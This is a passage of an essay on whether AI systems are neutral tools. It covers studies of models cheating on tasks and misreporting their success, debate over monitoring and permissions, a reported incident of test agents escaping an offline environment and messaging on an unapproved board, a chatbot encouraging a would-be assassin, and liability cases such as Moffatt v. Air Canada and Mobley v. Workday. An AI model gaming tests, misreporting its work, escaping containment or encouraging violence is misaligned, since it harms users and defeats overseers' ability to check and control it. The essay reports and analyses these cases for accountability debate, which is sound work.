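The same spread counts against the claim that the user alone decides what a tool does. Every model had the same tasks, yet one cheated almost 80 times as often as another. One knife may slice a carrot more neatly than another, but neither will throw away a colleague's food to make room on the cutting board.

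Users have some influence. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security firm Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. Without a warning, the models cheated in 33.0 per cent of runs. With a strict warning that listed forbidden behaviour and said cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5 per cent. But four models cheated more after a warning. The models also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the computers that ran the test. We would expect a system with an aim to make more use of one route when another is closed.

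A model's rate of cheating can also change with its surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and the rate was 94 per cent if someone had accepted the teammate's work. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. A buyer who picks a model because it rarely cheats when tested alone may therefore find that it cheats more often in a team of agents.

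Tests that tempt a model to cheat probably overstate how often it cheats in normal work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2 per cent of them. In one milder example, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it couldn't convert. That could be carelessness, and a cheating rate doesn't show how many cases involve an aim, but the user has to check the work either way.

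### AI as normal technology

The fullest recent defence of the tool view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal but remained under human control, and reject the idea of AI as a separate species.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly in high-stakes work, which would give people time to find faults and write rules. They argue that a new method has to become a product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work before it has much effect. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

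Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power. People gained control of their environment through technology as well as intelligence, and AI adds to that technology. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will far outdo trained people at tasks such as forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. They therefore expect that people using AI will be able to supervise other AI systems, and that this supervision will become a growing part of human work.

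People can supervise a program without approving every step. Engineers already give each program only the permissions it needs, monitor it for unusual activity and install switches that cut it off automatically. These measures can limit damage whether it comes from a fault, a criminal or a divergent aim. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if a system misread instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe, it would fail at smaller jobs first, so no sensible company would trust it with a larger one.

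Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts advanced AI's effects, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI was already spreading much faster than this history suggests. An employee can start using a chatbot without waiting for the company to redesign anything.

The evidence from 2026 also casts doubt on the argument about smaller jobs, which assumes that a system with the wrong aims will do badly on tests. A model that has learned to please its grader should do well on them, because it produces whatever it predicts they will reward. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports a further difficulty. AISI found that five leading models all cheated on security tasks, and most of them wouldn't admit it when asked.

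Physical and software barriers don't depend on the model's honesty, but they can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test escaped an offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Ward observes that in such incidents, the safeguard at every step was something a person could switch off.

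Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that people make technologies safe by learning from incidents like this. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it and no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. Nielsen gives a similar example from aviation, where fatal crashes of the Comet, an early jet airliner, gave other manufacturers a strong reason to improve their designs. Learning from accidents works well when the first ones are small enough to survive and people notice them in time.

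Permissions are probably the safeguard most like a knife's handle, because they work whatever the system's aims are. An agent that can't access a company's bank account can't spend the money in it. But a company that buys an agent to pay its invoices has to give it that access, and then rely on spending limits, monitoring and the agent's own behaviour.

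## Who is responsible for what a tool does

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its bank account, and the agent pays a forged invoice. If the agent is like a knife, the company bears the loss, because the tool is neutral and the company used it. But philosophers dispute whether even knives and guns are neutral, and it seems fair to hold users responsible mainly because they can usually control a tool and foresee what it will do.

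### Whether simple tools are neutral

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends the neutrality thesis, which holds that artefacts neither have values nor contain them. In a 2014 essay whose title begins *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*, he asks what a value inside an object would look like. He responds to a well-known story about Robert Moses, an official who shaped much of New York's road system and supposedly made the bridges over the Long Island parkways too low for buses, to keep poor and black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Pitt answers that anyone who examines such a bridge can find its stone and measure its clearance, but won't find prejudice in it. He adds that many people with different aims work on any large project, so it would be hard to say whose values the result contained.

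A low bridge keeps buses out regardless of what drivers want, and it still does so after its designer has died. This is true even though historians have questioned the story about Moses and Pitt is probably right that a bridge can't contain a value. The slogan about guns assumes that someone is holding the object and choosing what to do with it, but nobody uses a bridge that way.

Bruno Latour, the sociologist from whom Brey borrowed the hotel door, thought the slogan was wrong about guns too. A man who is angry enough to hurt someone, but not to kill, may end up killing if he has a gun in his hand. In Latour's view, the man and the gun both change when he picks it up, and the two together do the killing. Latour also discusses speed bumps, which slow down drivers who ignore a sign about schoolchildren but care about their car's suspension.

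A defender of neutrality can reply that the man still pulled the trigger, and that a court should convict him and not the gun. This is a fair objection to anyone who uses Latour to excuse the gunman, but the gun can still help explain the killing. If fewer angry people kill when they have no gun within reach, then the gun made a difference, and those who make and sell guns bear some of the responsibility too.

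The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek makes a similar argument about ultrasound scans in pregnancy. A scan shows the foetus as a patient with measurements that may be normal or abnormal. Parents who learn of a raised risk of Down's syndrome have to choose whether to have more tests, and perhaps whether to continue the pregnancy. Even refusing the scan becomes a choice. Verbeek doesn't blame the scanner, but he concludes that designers shape other people's moral choices whether they mean to or not, so they ought to think about this influence in advance.

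Whoever chooses the shape of a knife has some influence over how many stabbings are fatal, though far less than the people who do the stabbing. In 2005, three hospital doctors argued in the *British Medical Journal* for a ban on selling long, pointed kitchen knives. People often used such knives in stabbings, and chefs had told the doctors that the point wasn't essential for cooking.

Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical, or formal letter on Church teaching, calls AI a valuable tool but denies that technology is neutral. Francis had earlier told the G7 meeting that AI is a tool and that no innovation is neutral. Calling AI a tool conflicts with denying its neutrality only if tools must be neutral, as people who use the knife comparison tend to assume.

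A tool can be neutral in at least three senses: it contains no values, it suits every purpose equally, or it leaves people's behaviour unchanged. A knife may well be neutral in the first sense. It isn't neutral in the second, since a dagger is better for stabbing than a butter knife, or in the third. An AI system is even less neutral in the last two senses, because its makers influence what it does as well as what it is good for. When two companies' agents get the same task and one cheats far more often, the user's intentions can't explain the difference.

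### The responsibility gap

People usually blame someone for harm only if they had some control over what happened and could have foreseen it. We blame a driver who ignores a warning light and then loses the brakes, but not one whose brakes fail without warning a day after a careful service. Someone who stabs another person with a knife nearly always meets both conditions.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can create a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody meets the usual conditions for blame (summarised in Krook 2026, *The AI Criminal Mastermind*). Manufacturers have traditionally answered for defects in their products. But a machine that learns can behave in ways its manufacturer couldn't predict and no longer controls, so it seems unfair to blame the manufacturer. The machine can't take the blame either. On his account, society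 must either do without such machines or accept the gap.

Krook extends this to users of AI agents, who write the request but can't predict how the agent will carry it out. The agent may misinterpret the request, or follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. It also works under at least two sets of instructions, the developer's standing ones and the user's. The more people who contribute, the harder it is to find one who is to blame. Business ethicists call this the problem of many hands, and it also arises in companies that don't use AI.

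An AI agent can increase the number of people involved in an act by hiring them. In February 2026, an agent advertised on a site called RentAHuman for someone to meet its user outside a Barcelona club at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. That errand was harmless, but suppose an agent with a lawful goal hired a courier to carry something illegal. The courier might not know what was in the parcel, and the user might never have wanted it sent. The agent lacks the guilty mind that most serious crimes require. Krook thinks criminal law currently has no good way to deal with such a case.

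An English criminal case has already produced something close to a gap in responsibility. Jaswant Singh Chail, who was mentally ill, told a companion chatbot that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise." Police later arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. Nobody but Chail was held responsible, although a human friend who had sent the same messages could probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English courts require very little encouragement to find someone guilty on that basis.

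The gap is narrower than it looks, though, because blame doesn't require anyone to foresee the exact harm. Someone who leaves a large dog alone with a toddler can predict that it might bite, even if not which hand. Similarly, a manager who lets an AI agent promise refunds knows that it will sometimes promise the wrong ones. If she never checks its emails, she is careless in the ordinary sense, even if a particular mistake surprises her. Matthias's argument is strongest when everyone has taken reasonable care and the kind of harm is new. The July 2026 test comes close to this, because the testers hadn't realised they needed to tell the models not to deceive people, though they had also left the internet connected.

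### Owners, makers and employers

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, says we should not let such gaps open. In a 2010 chapter, she argued that robots are property. People own them completely and determine their goals and behaviour, either directly or by choosing how they acquire their intelligence. On this view, calling a robot a person or holding it responsible is a mistake because it lets the robot's owners and makers avoid responsibility.

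People at OpenAI gave o3 the aim of pleasing its grader only "indirectly", by choosing its training method. Nobody chose the aim itself, so Bryson's account is a poor description of where it came from. It is a better account of who should deal with the aim, since people at OpenAI chose the method and could change it.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, apply this argument to government offices. They call an arrangement in which responsibility gets lost an "ethics sink", and argue that design decisions create such sinks, not AI itself. If nobody can find out why an office refused a benefit, someone bought a system that keeps no proper records, or failed to say which official was in charge of it. They want clear lines of human accountability and staff who can check that the system is working. They would also keep AI out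 of any task where it would make the office less legitimate or less able to look after the public in the long run.

They also argue against holding the machine itself responsible. Accountability works on officials because people don't want to go to prison, and most would rather be promoted than demoted. A legal system can use these preferences to make people obey. It has no comparable hold over a chatbot, so fining or reprimanding it would change nothing.

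Yet Schmitz and Bryson consider "tool" an inadequate description of AI in government. Tools usually serve one purpose and get their meaning from the person using them, whereas a few global companies now sell general-purpose systems that they present as agents. Schmitz and Bryson instead compare AI to the structure of a bureaucracy. Rules and filing systems strongly affect what an office does, but they have no moral status, and the officials remain responsible.

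Legal systems already have ways to compensate people when nobody is clearly to blame. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. If the handle of a new knife snaps and the cook loses a finger, she has to prove the defect and the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A 2024 EU directive makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product under product liability law, and gives member states until 9 December 2026 to put its rules into national law.

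This fills only part of the gap. Judging whether an agent is defective because it gives dangerous advice once in 50,000 conversations is harder than seeing what is wrong with a snapped handle. European courts will have to ask how much safety the public is entitled to expect, taking into account that the product may keep learning after it is sold. The directive also mainly covers death, injury and damage to property or data, so someone who loses money through bad advice, or a job through a biased program, would have to rely on other law.

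Employers' liability is in some ways a better fit for an AI agent than product liability, because an employee can harm others without being defective. In English and American law, an employer is liable for wrongs that staff commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. The employer doesn't have to control each act. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) quotes a standard summary of American law: "all employers retain a right of control, however infrequently exercised". A company that runs an AI agent has a similar right, since it can change the agent's instructions or switch it off.

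The comparison with an employee isn't perfect. An employer is normally liable only if the employee did something wrong, and a court can't find a program negligent in the usual sense. The court would have to ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been negligent. Another difference is that an employer can discipline a careless clerk, who may then take more care.

There is a practical argument for making the company pay, whatever one thinks about blame. Suppose the water company's agent gives advice that costs customers £100,000 a year, and a clerk on £30,000 could catch 90% of the errors. The company saves £30,000 by not hiring the clerk if customers bear the loss, but saves £60,000 by hiring the clerk if it has to compensate them. The customers can't hire the clerk themselves, and few of them would know they needed one.

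### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, after their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for the lower fare after buying a ticket, so Moffatt booked a flight. Air Canada's staff later explained that the airline didn't allow this. Moffatt claimed the difference between the two fares, 880 Canadian dollars, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*.

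The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal member answered that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" (quoted in Foster and Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*). The airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from an ordinary page or the chatbot.

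The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about $812, including interest and fees, and the airline said it would comply. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple enough that they may reach the same conclusion on their own.

The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of a website, so it did not have to examine how the chatbot worked. Apparently nobody presented evidence about that or about who had designed it. The tribunal needed to establish only that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that the information was wrong, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Responsibility therefore fell on the airline, which had deployed the chatbot, and not on the chatbot's designer. When a knife causes harm, we usually hold its user responsible, but here Moffatt was the user, in the sense that he typed the questions, and also the person harmed.

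The airline would probably still have lost if the tribunal had compared the chatbot to a member of staff instead, since companies are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers. Air Canada could have been helped only if the tribunal had treated the chatbot as an independent person, which would have left Moffatt with a claim against a chatbot that has no money.

A court in the US state of Georgia reached the opposite result in 2025, ruling for OpenAI in the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist had asked ChatGPT a question and received a false answer about a real person, which he recognised as false within about an hour and a half. Chang argues that the journalist was still the one who decided, because he chose the question and judged the answer. Moffatt also chose the question, but was asking the airline about its own rules and was in no position to judge the answer.

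### Software that screens job applicants

Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through a platform that the software company Workday provides to employers. Every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening software discriminated by race, age and disability.

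American law against job discrimination applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Workday argued that it merely supplied software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in July 2024. She reasoned that, if Mobley's allegations were true, employers had handed over the traditional employer's task of rejecting applicants, and Workday's software was "participating in the decision-making process" rather than applying the employer's criteria by rote. She found no legal distinction between delegating that task to a person and delegating it to a program.

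The agent in this argument is Workday, the company. Lin didn't hold that the software was a legal agent, and she kept calling Workday's products "tools". She looked at what employers had delegated and to whom, and didn't need to settle whether a program can decide or only choose.

At the hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its software to reject everyone who attended a historically black college, then sells it to employers who don't know this. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the discrimination before anyone could sue it for discriminating intentionally. If the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be, and Lin considered this the gap that liability for agents exists to fill.

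She also explained when a software company isn't an agent. Chang builds on her examples and proposes that liability should depend on how much weight the software has in the decision.

| What the company supplies | Is it the employer's agent? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet, which the employer uses to remove everyone over 40 | No | Lin |
| An email program, which the employer uses to send rejections | No | Lin |
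| A published model that the employer downloads and runs itself | No | Chang |
| Recommendations that recruiters weigh against other information | No | Chang |
| Recommendations that recruiters almost never override | Yes | Chang |
| Software that rejects people at the screening stage | Yes, if the allegations are true | Lin |

The same product could fit either of the two rows about recommendations, depending on the office using it. Under Chang's test, whether a vendor is an agent depends partly on how often recruiters overrule its software, which the vendor may not know. Chang suggests that marketing can be evidence, such as a vendor's promise to cut recruiters' screening time by a certain percentage.

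Nobody has yet proved discrimination. In 2024, Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley argue that the software disadvantages certain groups, even if nobody intended it to. In May 2025, Mobley met the standard for a provisional group action on age, which Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls "the low bar". More than 15,000 people have since joined. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the court also allowed claims under Californian law in June 2026.

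On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age group and to refuse other proposed groups that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that recruiters and managers decide whom to reject. It also says applicants reported the same results from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that didn't. If that is right, the software may not have caused the rejections. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

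Workday, the defendant, calls its own product a tool. If the court accepts that description, applicants will have to sue employers one at a time, and may never learn which of them used the software. Under Lin's theory, Workday would be liable alongside the employers, who can't escape liability by delegating.

Some American states have dealt with the problem through rules that do not require a court to decide whether the software is a tool. A California rule from October 2025 defines an employer's agent as anyone who carries out, on the employer's behalf, a function traditionally performed by the employer, including through an automated system. A Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

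### The inventor's instrument

Patent law raises the same question about credit. In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office revised its guidance on AI-assisted inventions. The office now treats AI systems as tools of human inventors, comparable to laboratory equipment, software and research databases, though it accepts that they may generate ideas. Three years earlier, a federal appeals court had ruled that only a human being can be an inventor, after the computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his AI system as the sole inventor on two patent applications.

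The guidance replaced a February 2024 version, under which examiners used a test for joint inventors to decide whether the person had contributed significantly. The office now says that test doesn't apply when one person works with an AI system, because a machine can't be a joint inventor. Examiners now ask whether the person conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing.

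Calling AI an instrument means that neither the machine nor its maker is listed as an inventor, just as a microscope's manufacturer has no share in what a biologist discovers with it. It also makes a person answerable for the claim of inventorship, because inventors must declare that they believe they are the original inventors, and a deliberately false declaration is a crime.

But an AI model can generate candidate molecules, which a microscope can't. Suppose a chemist uses an AI model to find a compound that blocks a certain enzyme, and it returns a structure she would never have thought of. She tests it and it works. The patent office considers the model her instrument, but it is hard to say that she formed the idea of the compound before the model displayed it. If she didn't conceive it and the model legally can't have, the compound may have no inventor, and without an inventor it can't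 be patented. She would therefore have a strong incentive to exaggerate her part. The office's guidance doesn't have the force of law, so a court might apply a different standard for inventorship.

### "Tool" as a legal category

Air Canada resisted having its chatbot described as part of its own equipment, while Workday insists that it only sells equipment. Each company preferred the description that would make someone else answerable. Calling software a tool can therefore help or hinder accountability. Treating the chatbot as a tool made Air Canada pay for the chatbot's mistake, but treating Workday's software as one could shield the company that knows most about how it works.

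These cases suggest that calling AI a tool can be a sound way to assign liability even when it describes the system badly. It works when it makes a person or company liable who can prevent the harm, or at least pay for it, and who can't shift that liability to a machine. The patent guidance meets this standard when it holds a person responsible for a declaration, but it does little to show where an idea came from.

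Lawyers are used to categories of this kind. They treat a company as a person so that people can sue it, without assuming it has a mind.
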